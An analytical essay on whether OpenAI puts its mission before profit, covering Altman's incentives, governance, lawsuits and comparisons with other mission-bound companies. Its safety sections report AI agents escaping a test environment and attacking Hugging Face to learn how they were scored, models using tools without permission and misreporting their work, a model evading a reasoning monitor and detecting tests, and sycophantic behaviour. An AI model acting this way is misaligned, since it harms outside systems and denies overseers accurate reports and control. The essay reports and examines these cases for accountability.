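Altman's claim that he doesn't work for money is believable, but people look for a hidden motive when a powerful man says this. Guiducci suggested one, asking whether Altman does the job for power. Altman replied that this "would be closer to true". He said he does it because it is the most interesting and impactful job in the world, and because he wants to leave a mark.

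His answer matters to the promise because a wish for impact can conflict with the mission as easily as a wish for money. Stopping work on a dangerous model might not cost Altman any money, but it could let Anthropic or Google take the lead and make his job less important. Someone who wants to influence history may find that harder to accept than being less wealthy.

He also seems to care about the price for reasons other than money. In November 2025, when the investor Brad Gerstner asked him how OpenAI could afford its computing commitments, Altman offered to find a buyer for Gerstner's shares. He then said he sometimes wished OpenAI were public so that people predicting its collapse could bet against the stock, and that he "would love to see them get burned", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. He was irritated and partly joking, but the remark suggests that he regards a rising price as proof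 that his critics are wrong, so he may dislike seeing it fall.

His other investments give him a financial interest in OpenAI's decisions too. The Wall Street Journal estimated in 2024 that his holdings in startups and other companies were worth at least $2.8 billion. He was an early investor in the chip company Cerebras, which in January 2026 agreed to supply OpenAI with computing power worth more than $10 billion. He has also backed Helion, a fusion company that hopes to sell electricity to data centres. He owned shares in Reddit when OpenAI agreed to pay for Reddit's content. OpenAI said that another executive led that deal and that OpenAI's independent directors approved it.

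Such safeguards can prevent Altman from negotiating with himself, but they don't remove his broader interest in OpenAI spending heavily, because some of his companies could sell less if OpenAI cut back. Brockman's interests also overlap with Altman's. In court, Brockman disclosed stakes in two startups that Altman had backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman*.

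On balance, a leader without shares is freer to let the price fall. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was discussing a 7% stake for Altman, then worth about $10.5 billion, although the board said it hadn't discussed specific figures. If he had received that stake and still owned 7%, it would have been worth about $60 billion at the March valuation, and a 40% fall would have cost him $24 billion. Few people could ignore a loss that large when deciding whether a model is safe enough to sell.

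The argument against Altman having so little to lose financially is that it would make him harder to hold to account. Companies give their chief executives shares so that they lose money when they run the business badly. If Altman wasted $50 billion on data centres and the share price crashed, he could call it the cost of the mission and lose almost nothing, while investors and staff lost a great deal. OpenAI's board also can't punish him by cutting his pay, because he gets almost none. It could dismiss him, but when the nonprofit's board did that in 2023, he was back within days.

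This is a serious objection to Altman's position as a manager, but a weaker one to his promise. Owning shares would make him answer to investors, whom he has promised to disappoint when the mission requires it, but it wouldn't make him take the mission more seriously. Only directors willing to examine his decisions, including those he says he made for the mission, can do that.

OpenAI may still give Altman shares. The unofficial list that circulated in spring 2026 recorded his stake as "None/Pending", according to The VC Corner, which may mean only that its compilers expected a grant. In September he still had none and regretted it, and boards often settle executives' pay before an IPO. The terms of a grant would matter more than its size. In 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved an award for Musk that depends partly on the company's market value reaching a series of targets. A similar award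 would give Altman a financial reason to focus on the share price, which he has promised to put second. Shares that he couldn't sell for ten years would fit his appeal to patient investors much better, although they would still lose value if OpenAI permanently gave up a profitable product.

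## Has OpenAI put its mission before money so far?

OpenAI has sometimes put safety before sales, but each time it seems to have lost only weeks of revenue. In 2026 it paused training, restricted one model and cancelled another. There is no public case of it permanently giving up a large source of income for its mission. It also reportedly broke a promise to provide computing power for safety research, and lawsuits allege that it was careless with its models. Courts have not ruled on most of those allegations.

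A company that cared only about money would still delay a product to avoid a scandal, so a short delay that also protects OpenAI's reputation is weak evidence that it puts its mission first. Permanently abandoning a profitable product without pressure from regulators or the press would be strong evidence. The critics' examples need the same care, because companies also release harmful products by mistake, not only to make money.

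### The Hugging Face attack and the training pause

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, could attack computer systems. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The independent evaluator METR found that about 700 agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. Fortune reported that Altman described the incident as OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call.

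The mission seemed to require OpenAI to stop making its models more capable until it could contain them, and OpenAI partly did so. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company stopped certain advanced training for two weeks while it isolated its training systems and expanded its monitoring. It then continued with smaller projects under stricter controls. The two weeks were apparently over by 18 August, when Forlini (2026) reported the pause in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. But OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, according to Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026). It restarted that run on 28 August.

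OpenAI was also slowing the release of its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" abilities in cyberattack. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI later concluded that Astra had reached this level. It strengthened the safeguards and released the model in early September, less than a month after the warning. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

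*Path to Astra* presents these as the company's own decisions and doesn't mention the Safety and Security Committee, so they are better evidence of what OpenAI's managers will do than of what the nonprofit can make them do.

The pause can't have cost much by OpenAI's standards. OpenAI spends about $1.8 billion a week, based on its third-quarter figures. If everyone there had done nothing for two weeks, it would have wasted about $3.6 billion, less than 3% of the money on its balance sheet. But only some training stopped, and ChatGPT stayed on sale throughout. The new safeguards are a more lasting burden. ThreatCluster's *OpenAI Halts Major AI Training Due to Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), summarising a report in The Register, put the increase in overhead at 20% for some workloads. OpenAI also warned Astra's users that safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, and at first it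 gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced security features.

OpenAI risked losing more ground to Anthropic, its main rival, than it did, though. Days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had insisted that it didn't need to slow down, and both companies were preparing to go public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In early September, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused some training for several weeks (Nolan, 2026). Unless OpenAI knew about Anthropic's pause when it began its own, it deserves some credit for accepting that risk.

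OpenAI also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the attack, according to Fortune (2026). This might have been a bigger sacrifice than the pause, but OpenAI hasn't named the model or said whether it had planned to sell it.

The pause came after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, when almost any developer would have felt pressure to stop. An earlier pause would have been much better evidence that OpenAI puts its mission before money. Fortune (2026) reports that critics asked why OpenAI didn't end the test and pause training when it discovered that its agents had set up an improvised message board. Critics also objected that OpenAI gave the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, only six days at its offices. OpenAI limited their investigation to the Hugging Face attack, leaving out the agents' earlier attempts to break out and move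 through OpenAI's own network.

### California's lawsuit over the attack

California alleges in its lawsuit, filed on 16 November 2026, that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. No court has ruled on the allegation.

OpenAI had already published part of its defence in *Path to Astra*, where it wrote that, based on later testing, the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the attack. This suggests that OpenAI was protecting its customers, but it also means that the company had effective safeguards and ran the test without them. There can be an innocent reason for that, since a test of what a model can do is less informative if safeguards make the model refuse. But a developer that turns the safeguards off has to isolate the model much more carefully, and OpenAI evidently failed to do so.

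After the attack, OpenAI built a test that gave models a chance to attack the systems around them instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, tried this in 56% of tests when run without production safeguards. Astra never tried. That looks like a large improvement, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that Astra was very good at recognising when it was being tested, so it might behave worse outside tests.

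The lawsuit could produce better evidence about Altman's promise than the pause did. Careful isolation costs money and slows research. If internal messages showed that managers had rejected stronger protections to get results sooner, that would mean OpenAI had put its commercial position before its mission. If they showed that engineers had simply misjudged what the agents could do, the attack would be a serious failure of competence but little evidence about OpenAI's priorities.

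### The model OpenAI didn't sell

OpenAI's strongest example of putting its mission before money is GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would hold back the model, which it had planned to launch in October, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

The fullest account is Zeff's (2026) Wall Street Journal article, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. Researchers had raised concerns about the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, during internal testing. It was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to press on with a task without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't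 quite meet the bar".

The Associated Press described the decision as a delay. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) also reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that agents had entered government websites without authorisation. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra at all. This fits with OpenAI moving on to later models and launching GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

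Customers therefore got a new top model seven weeks after the announcement. That was about two and a half to seven weeks later than planned, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out. OpenAI's revenue was nearly $1 billion a week. If the cancelled model would have increased sales by 10%, which is only a guess, OpenAI lost between $230 million and $650 million. The larger figure is a little over 1% of a year's revenue.

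The lack of a new top model in October may also have contributed to OpenAI's flat revenue that autumn, but the company still had other new models to offer. GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model for everyday work, was on sale before GPT-6.2 arrived, as the prices in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) show. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, gives safety results for another model in the same family, GPT-6.1 Terra.

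OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files doesn't want the agent to lie about its work or use tools without permission. The announcement came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump about safety, after a summer of alarming incidents. Another incident could have cost OpenAI more than it would have earned from seven extra weeks of sales.

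Still, OpenAI could have released the model with a warning, as AI companies often do when a model has known faults. Instead, it gave up a launch that was days or weeks away because its own researchers objected, and it publicly admitted that the model was less honest than its predecessor. The decision is better evidence for Altman's promise than the August pause, because GPT-6.1 Astra had not yet harmed anyone outside the company.

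### Did GPT-6.2 meet the bar?

Altman explained the standard in an October interview with POLITICO. According to *Sam Altman*, a condensed Chinese version of the interview, he declined to give the test results. He did say that besides being smarter than the last model, a new one had to be more robust, follow limits better and cause fewer unintended side effects.

GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't clearly meet that standard. According to Mowshowitz's review of the safety report OpenAI published with the model, it did about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale. These tests measure whether a model behaves as people intend. But GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, which sounds close to the dishonesty for which OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1 Astra. In some tests it was also better at evading a monitor that reads the model's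 written reasoning.

OpenAI may reasonably have judged these faults smaller than GPT-6.1 Astra's, and it added what it called its strongest safeguards yet. Outsiders can't compare the two models without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for reporting some of the bad results plainly, but argued that similar scores mean the company is losing ground, because the tests become less reliable as models improve.

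OpenAI did use part of the seven weeks to fix a problem that outsiders had found. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, began testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that, with OpenAI's external filters turned off, rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. After the testers reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout.

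Decisions like the one about GPT-6.1 Astra depend on researchers who are willing to object. POLITICO asked Altman about a report that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, regarded by some as whistleblowers, for giving confidential information to outside organisations. Altman wouldn't discuss individuals. He said that OpenAI supports outside testing but that people must respect confidentiality agreements. This rule is normal for a company, but strict enforcement could discourage staff from speaking up about the next model.

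On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, but so far this is only a forecast. If OpenAI kept a model off the market for a year while competitors sold something similar, that would be strong evidence that it puts its mission before money.

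Axios also reported that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI would lose sales, but it could still use the models to write code and speed up its research, so it might gain an advantage over its rivals. Keeping the models internal also wouldn't prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face.

### The board that dismissed Altman

The nonprofit's directors have dismissed OpenAI's chief executive once. On 17 November 2023, four of the six removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave the public no examples, and he returned as chief executive five days later.

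The board's decision to fire Altman put a lot of money at risk. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Microsoft had committed around $13 billion to the company. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any employees who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Altman returned with a new board, which kept only one of the four directors who had voted to fire him.

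People still disagree about what the mission required. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly withheld information, including about the company's safety processes, and that the board could no longer believe what he told it. The New York Times reported that when executives warned her that OpenAI might collapse, she answered that this could be consistent with the mission. Staff were outraged, but she had a point, because the directors had a duty to the mission, not to the business.

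OpenAI relies on the law firm WilmerHale's review of Altman's firing. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the directors fired Altman because they had lost trust in him, not out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI didn't publish the full report, so outsiders can't check how the firm reached these conclusions.

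If WilmerHale was right, the dispute became a conflict between mission and money only when the directors had to choose between their own judgment and the survival of the business. They lost partly because of money, but also because many employees admired Altman and thought the board had handled his dismissal badly by not explaining it.

The Foundation's legal powers over OpenAI Group can't make the researchers stay. A future board would have a better chance of keeping them if it could identify a specific dangerous model.

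### Computing power for safety

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years.

This is a good test of OpenAI's priorities because it had promised a definite amount of computing power, which it could also use to make money. AI companies never have enough of it, and the chips that safety researchers use aren't available for training new products or answering customers' questions.

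Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received its share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had largely failed to keep the pledge. People who had worked on the team or closely with it told the magazine that the team actually got between 1% and 2%, much of it on OpenAI's oldest and worst chips.

Some of the gap could come from measuring against different totals. OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had in mid-2023. According to its finance chief, Sarah Friar, its capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 capacity would have been about 2% of the 2025 total. But this growth can't explain why the team was short of computing power in its first year, when the pledge was still worth a large share of the total.

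The same growth makes the pledge look easier to keep, because OpenAI had promised a fixed amount, which became a smaller part of its resources every year. OpenAI still reportedly failed to provide it.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. That August he said OpenAI would devote at least 20% of its computing resources to safety work across the whole company.

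In one respect this was a bigger promise, because it seemed to cover all of OpenAI's computing power and not just what it had in 2023. But it was also much easier to keep, because many kinds of work can count as safety, including filters that stop ChatGPT from insulting customers, which OpenAI needs to sell its products anyway. The superalignment team, by contrast, was supposed to work on a problem that might earn OpenAI nothing for years.

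Of the cases critics cite, this one counts most directly against Altman's promise. There was no emergency, the team's leaders asked for the computing power OpenAI had publicly offered, and managers reportedly gave priority to other uses. The main weakness of the evidence is that it comes from former employees and unnamed sources, since OpenAI has never published how much the team received.

### ChatGPT's effect on its users

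Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits over alleged harms. It says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

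These are allegations, and terrible outcomes don't by themselves prove that OpenAI chose money over its users. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. With 1.2 billion weekly users, that would be 1.8 million people. Some of them would come to harm no matter how carefully OpenAI designed the chatbot, and some probably get help from it.

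Two episodes involving GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT for much of 2024 and 2025, reveal more about OpenAI's priorities. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the model's main safety tests into one week to meet a launch date. Employees said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff.

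In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that caused the model to flatter people and agree with them far too much. Some expert testers had said beforehand that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users in trials liked it. It began withdrawing the update three days later, and afterwards wrote that launching it had been "the wrong call".

People like flattery and come back for more of it, so a company that follows its usage figures can end up with a harmful product without anyone deciding to put money first. Altman's promise doesn't help much here, because it applies when the mission and returns are in tension, and the managers who approved the update apparently saw only good news from users and a vague doubt from testers.

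OpenAI deserves credit for acting quickly and explaining its mistake in detail. It later added parental controls and a system that estimates users' ages, both of which probably reduce how much some teenagers use ChatGPT. Its treatment of GPT-4o was less consistent. It replaced the model with GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying customers within days because they complained. When it finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, so the decision cost it very little money.

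If the states win, a court could order OpenAI to change ChatGPT or pay penalties. Losing money because the law required it wouldn't show that OpenAI puts its mission first. OpenAI would give better evidence of that by making ChatGPT less absorbing for vulnerable users before any court told it to, and accepting a lasting fall in use.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit came closest to testing in court whether OpenAI had kept to its mission. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. He sued in a California state court in February 2024, dropped the case, and filed a new one in federal court that August.

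He claimed that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had taken his donations for a charity and then used the charity to make themselves and their investors rich. By the time of the trial, his main claims were unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, which means misusing money given for a charitable purpose. He also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach. He asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo the restructuring, and order OpenAI and Microsoft to hand over up to $134 billion to the nonprofit.

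OpenAI replied that Musk had never donated on the condition that it stay purely a nonprofit. In 2017 he had supported creating a for-profit company, as long as he controlled it, and he had proposed merging OpenAI with Tesla. OpenAI called the suit an attempt to hurt a competitor, since Musk had founded his own AI company, xAI, in 2023.

In 2017 Brockman wrote in his private journal that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him. Musk's lawyers used this as evidence that OpenAI's leaders knew they were betraying him. OpenAI said the lawyers had taken the journal out of context, and that Brockman had been thinking about what to do if Musk refused to compromise.

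The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026. On 18 May the jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it immediately and dismissed his claims. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, so his claim was too late if he knew, or had reason to know, about the alleged wrong before August 2021. OpenAI had created its for-profit arm and taken $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, and had announced both publicly.

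The court therefore didn't decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. OpenAI won, but that doesn't mean that a judge or jury approved of what it did with the charity, and the trial didn't prove Musk's accusation either. Musk said he would appeal, but an appeals court would first have to decide whether he had sued in time.

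## Have other companies kept such promises after listing?

Companies have kept promises like Altman's for years after listing when the people who controlled the votes wanted to. But some of those people later changed their minds. At Etsy, where ordinary shareholders elected the board, a falling share price helped end the promise about two years after the IPO. Anthropic, the company most like OpenAI, has been listed for just over two weeks.

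### Google's founders kept the votes

In a letter to investors in Google's 2004 prospectus, Larry Page and Sergey Brin wrote that Google was not a conventional company and didn't intend to become one, much as Altman says of OpenAI. They said they would accept worse short-term results if shareholders gained in the long term, and that they wouldn't forecast quarterly earnings. They also wanted Google to do good in the world, even if it meant giving up some short-term gains.

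Google backed the letter with two classes of shares. The public bought shares with one vote each, while the founders and other insiders held shares with ten. Page and Brin told buyers that they would have little influence over strategy.

Google kept its promise about quarterly results. In January 2006 it missed Wall Street's expectations and its shares fell about 7% the next day, but it still didn't start forecasting its earnings. This was fairly easy for Google, which had made a profit of about $106 million the year before it filed for its IPO and didn't need to sell more shares to survive.

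Google's record on doing good is more mixed. In 2010 it stopped censoring its search results in China and moved the service to Hong Kong, giving up much of its business in a huge market. Analysts put its Chinese revenue at a few hundred million dollars a year, out of nearly $24 billion in total. In 2018, after employees protested, Google promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025, when Page and Brin still held about 51% of the votes. Their control meant that no other shareholder could have forced them to drop the promise, but it didn't oblige them to keep it. *Don't Be Evil*, the motto Google put in its prospectus, wasn't legally binding either, as ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) points out.

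Investors don't seem to mind founders having this much power. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites data going back to 1980 from the finance professor Jay Ritter. He found that technology companies with more than one class of shares outperformed similar stocks by roughly 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with a single class lagged by 2.4 points. This doesn't prove that founders' control raises returns, since founders of the most promising companies can most easily demand it.

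OpenAI's public shareholders will have as little say over the board as Google's. But Altman has no votes of his own to protect him, and the Foundation's directors could dismiss him for keeping his promise or for breaking it. OpenAI also loses too much money to ignore its share price for as long as Google could.

### Etsy's shareholders could replace the board

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, listed in April 2015 at $16 a share. It was a certified B Corp, meaning the nonprofit B Lab had approved its treatment of workers, communities and the environment. Certification is voluntary and doesn't make a company a public benefit corporation, a legal status Etsy never had. Etsy had one class of shares, so its founders and managers couldn't outvote public shareholders.

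Etsy's shares closed at $30 on their first day, but two years later they traded at around $11. The company lost $54 million in 2015 and $30 million in 2016. In May 2017 the hedge fund black-and-white Capital, which owned about 2% of Etsy, publicly called for lower costs and a possible sale. On the same day Etsy replaced its chief executive, Chad Dickerson, with Josh Silverman, a board member, and announced its first job cuts. By the end of June it had said it would cut about 22% of its workforce.

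Etsy would have had to become a PBC to keep its certification. Silverman decided against converting, and Etsy gave up the certification at the end of 2017.

The hedge fund probably wasn't the only cause. Etsy's directors announced the change of leadership on the day the fund made its demands public, so they must have been planning it already. Other large investors had also been buying shares, and a company with Etsy's costs might have needed cuts whoever owned it. Etsy also kept some of its ideals. In 2019 it began paying to offset the carbon emissions from all its deliveries.

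After the change, Etsy's share price rose more than twentyfold by late 2021, helped by the pandemic, but it later lost most of that gain. Etsy also charged sellers more, raising its fee on each sale from 3.5% to 5% in 2018 and to 6.5% in 2022.

OpenAI is losing far more money than Etsy did, but an activist investor with 2% of its shares couldn't threaten to elect new directors. The investor would have to persuade the Foundation's board that the mission required a change of strategy. That could happen if OpenAI were running out of money.

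### Public benefit corporations on the stock market

Few PBCs have listed, and those that did before Anthropic were much smaller than OpenAI. The PBC form is supposed to help directors who put a public purpose ahead of a higher price. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted by ABC News, argues that Twitter's directors had to accept Elon Musk's very high offer for the company even if they thought he was the wrong person to run it, whereas a PBC's directors could have considered more than the price.

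Laureate Education's experience suggests that directors may use this freedom sparingly. In 2017 Laureate became the first PBC to list on a major American exchange. Its universities had more than a million students in 25 countries. In January 2020 its board said it would consider selling each of its businesses to unlock value for shareholders. Laureate then sold most of them, kept its universities in Mexico and Peru, and paid much of the money to shareholders. The sales didn't clearly betray the purpose of offering education, because students could go on studying under new owners. But the board's stated reason was the value of the shares, and Laureate's PBC status didn't prevent the sales.

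AppHarvest is a worse case. It grew tomatoes in giant greenhouses in Kentucky and listed in 2021 as a PBC, promising to bring good jobs to Appalachia. Its harvests disappointed investors, and its share price collapsed. Workers later told the magazine Grist that they had endured dangerous heat, that the company had cut benefits, and that it had come to rely on contract workers from abroad. AppHarvest went bankrupt in July 2023. A company that runs out of cash can't protect its purpose for long, even if its directors want to.

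Veeva Systems, a software company, provides some evidence that investors can accept a listed company becoming a PBC. It had been listed for more than seven years when it asked shareholders to approve the change in 2021, and about 99% of the votes cast were in favour. But Veeva was very profitable, and its purpose includes making its customers more productive, which it would want to do anyway.

Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon studied the charters of the most economically important PBCs in *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation* (2021). They found that most of the stated purposes were too vague to have legal force or reliably constrain the company. They did not measure how the companies behaved, and too few PBCs have listed to estimate confidently how the form affects profits or purpose. OpenAI's purpose is just as broad as those they criticised, but none of these companies had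 anything like OpenAI's mission-only rule, or a charity that could replace the whole board.

### A foundation that wanted better results

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish company that makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. It owns about 28% of the shares, roughly the same financial stake as OpenAI's foundation has in OpenAI, but has about 77% of the votes.

From mid-2024 Novo Nordisk lost ground to Eli Lilly in the American market, and by October 2025 its shares had fallen by about two-thirds. It had already replaced its chief executive and announced 9,000 job cuts. The foundation thought the board had been too slow to understand the market and wanted to replace many of its members, but the board preferred a more gradual change. When they couldn't agree, the chairman and six other directors said they would leave, and in November the foundation used its votes to install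 their successors. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation and had once run the company, became the new chairman.

Outside shareholders could not have replaced the board so quickly. Despite the change, Novo Nordisk's shares fell by more than 15% in a day in February 2026, when the company forecast lower sales for the year.

The foundation was acting in line with its statutes, which require it to provide a stable basis for the Novo companies' business and research as well as to support science and humanitarian causes. The OpenAI Foundation's mission includes no duty to make OpenAI Group commercially successful, so its directors would have less excuse for dismissing a board over a low share price. They would still have a motive, because nearly all of the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares. If OpenAI Group's board held back a model and the share price fell by two-thirds, the Foundation,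 whose directors are best placed to dismiss that board, would lose well over $100 billion.

### A state that stopped a sale

Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, left his fortune to a trust that runs a school for poor children. By 2002 the trust held about 31% of the Hershey company's shares and 77% of its votes. More than half of the trust's money was in Hershey shares, and that July the trustees decided to sell the company to spread its investments.

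People in the town of Hershey were furious because a buyer might close the factories. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who supervised the state's charities, asked a court to block the sale, and a judge did so in early September. The chewing-gum company Wrigley still offered $12.5 billion, but the trustees rejected the offer by 10 votes to 7. Pennsylvania then passed a law requiring such trustees to notify the attorney general before they give up control of a company.

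The Hershey case is good evidence that a state can overrule a charity that controls a listed company, even with billions of dollars at stake, but weaker evidence that the state will enforce the charity's purpose. The trust existed to educate children, and its school could have used the money. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008) that stopping the sale cost Hershey's shareholders about $2.7 billion, including roughly $850 million for the trust itself. Fisher was also running for governor, and the townspeople could vote in that election.

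California and Delaware have the same kind of authority over the OpenAI Foundation, as well as written agreements with it. But OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity, most of whom can't vote in either state. A court can also block a single sale more easily than it can supervise years of decisions about models, prices and advertising. The Hershey case suggests that if the mission conflicted with jobs in San Francisco, an attorney general might be tempted to choose the jobs.

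### What research says about foundation-owned companies

Foundations control many of Denmark's largest companies, including Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk, so most of the research on foundation ownership comes from there. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has led much of it. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), he and three colleagues compared foundation-owned Danish companies with others. The foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. Earlier studies had found them about as profitable as companies with ordinary investors.

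These results support Altman's claim that a nonprofit can govern a successful business with patience. But Danish foundations typically received their shares from founders whose companies were already well established, and no Danish brewery has had to finance cash burn on OpenAI's scale. The studies also measured profits, debt and survival, which do not show whether a foundation made its company give up money for a public purpose. And companies with foundations may differ from others in other ways that help them survive.

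A related study is less encouraging for OpenAI. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Henry Hansmann and Thomsen examined 113 foundation-owned Danish companies between 2003 and 2008. They scored each foundation on how separate its board was from the company's management, and found that companies earned higher returns when the separation was greater. The OpenAI Foundation would score low, because nine of its eleven directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. The study can't prove that separation causes higher returns. But if overlapping boards supervise a company less well even when the agreed goal is profit, they are unlikely to do better with a goal as hard to measure as benefiting humanity.

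### When a company's guardians cost its owner money

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School count only three companies that have ever given people other than investors the power to override investors for the sake of a mission: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's (paper described in Gioino, 2026, *Harvard Law*). Their count seems to leave out foundations like Novo Nordisk's, which are themselves large investors.

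When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission and choose its own successors. In 2021 that board announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would stop licensing its ice cream to its Israeli partner. Several American states sold their Unilever investments in protest. Unilever's shares fell 8% in the first week and more than a fifth over six months. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream, which the board had tried to prevent. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

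Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians can hurt investors and their own mission at the same time. But the boycott probably didn't cause the whole fall in Unilever's share price. Toward the end of those six months, investors were also angry about the company's attempt to buy GSK's consumer health business for £50 billion.

OpenAI's investors couldn't do what Unilever did, because the Foundation controls the parent company and not just a brand inside it. But Fried told Gioino he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the October 2025 agreements, should the structure make it hard to list at a reasonable valuation. The attorneys general could refuse, and Bonta, who is suing OpenAI, has little reason to help. Still, OpenAI has already persuaded two states to approve one restructuring by arguing that it needed investors' money.

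### Anthropic's trust

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI wasn't taking safety seriously enough. Like OpenAI Group, it is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company didn't think PBC status was enough because it doesn't make directors accountable to the public or give them an incentive to serve it. Anthropic therefore created a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), Anthropic's outside lawyers on the project, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust would gain the power to elect a majority of the board over time. The trust now appoints four of the seven directors.

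Anthropic added another layer of control for its IPO. The table shows who holds each of its five share classes, based on the prospectus and Lichtenberg's account of it.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
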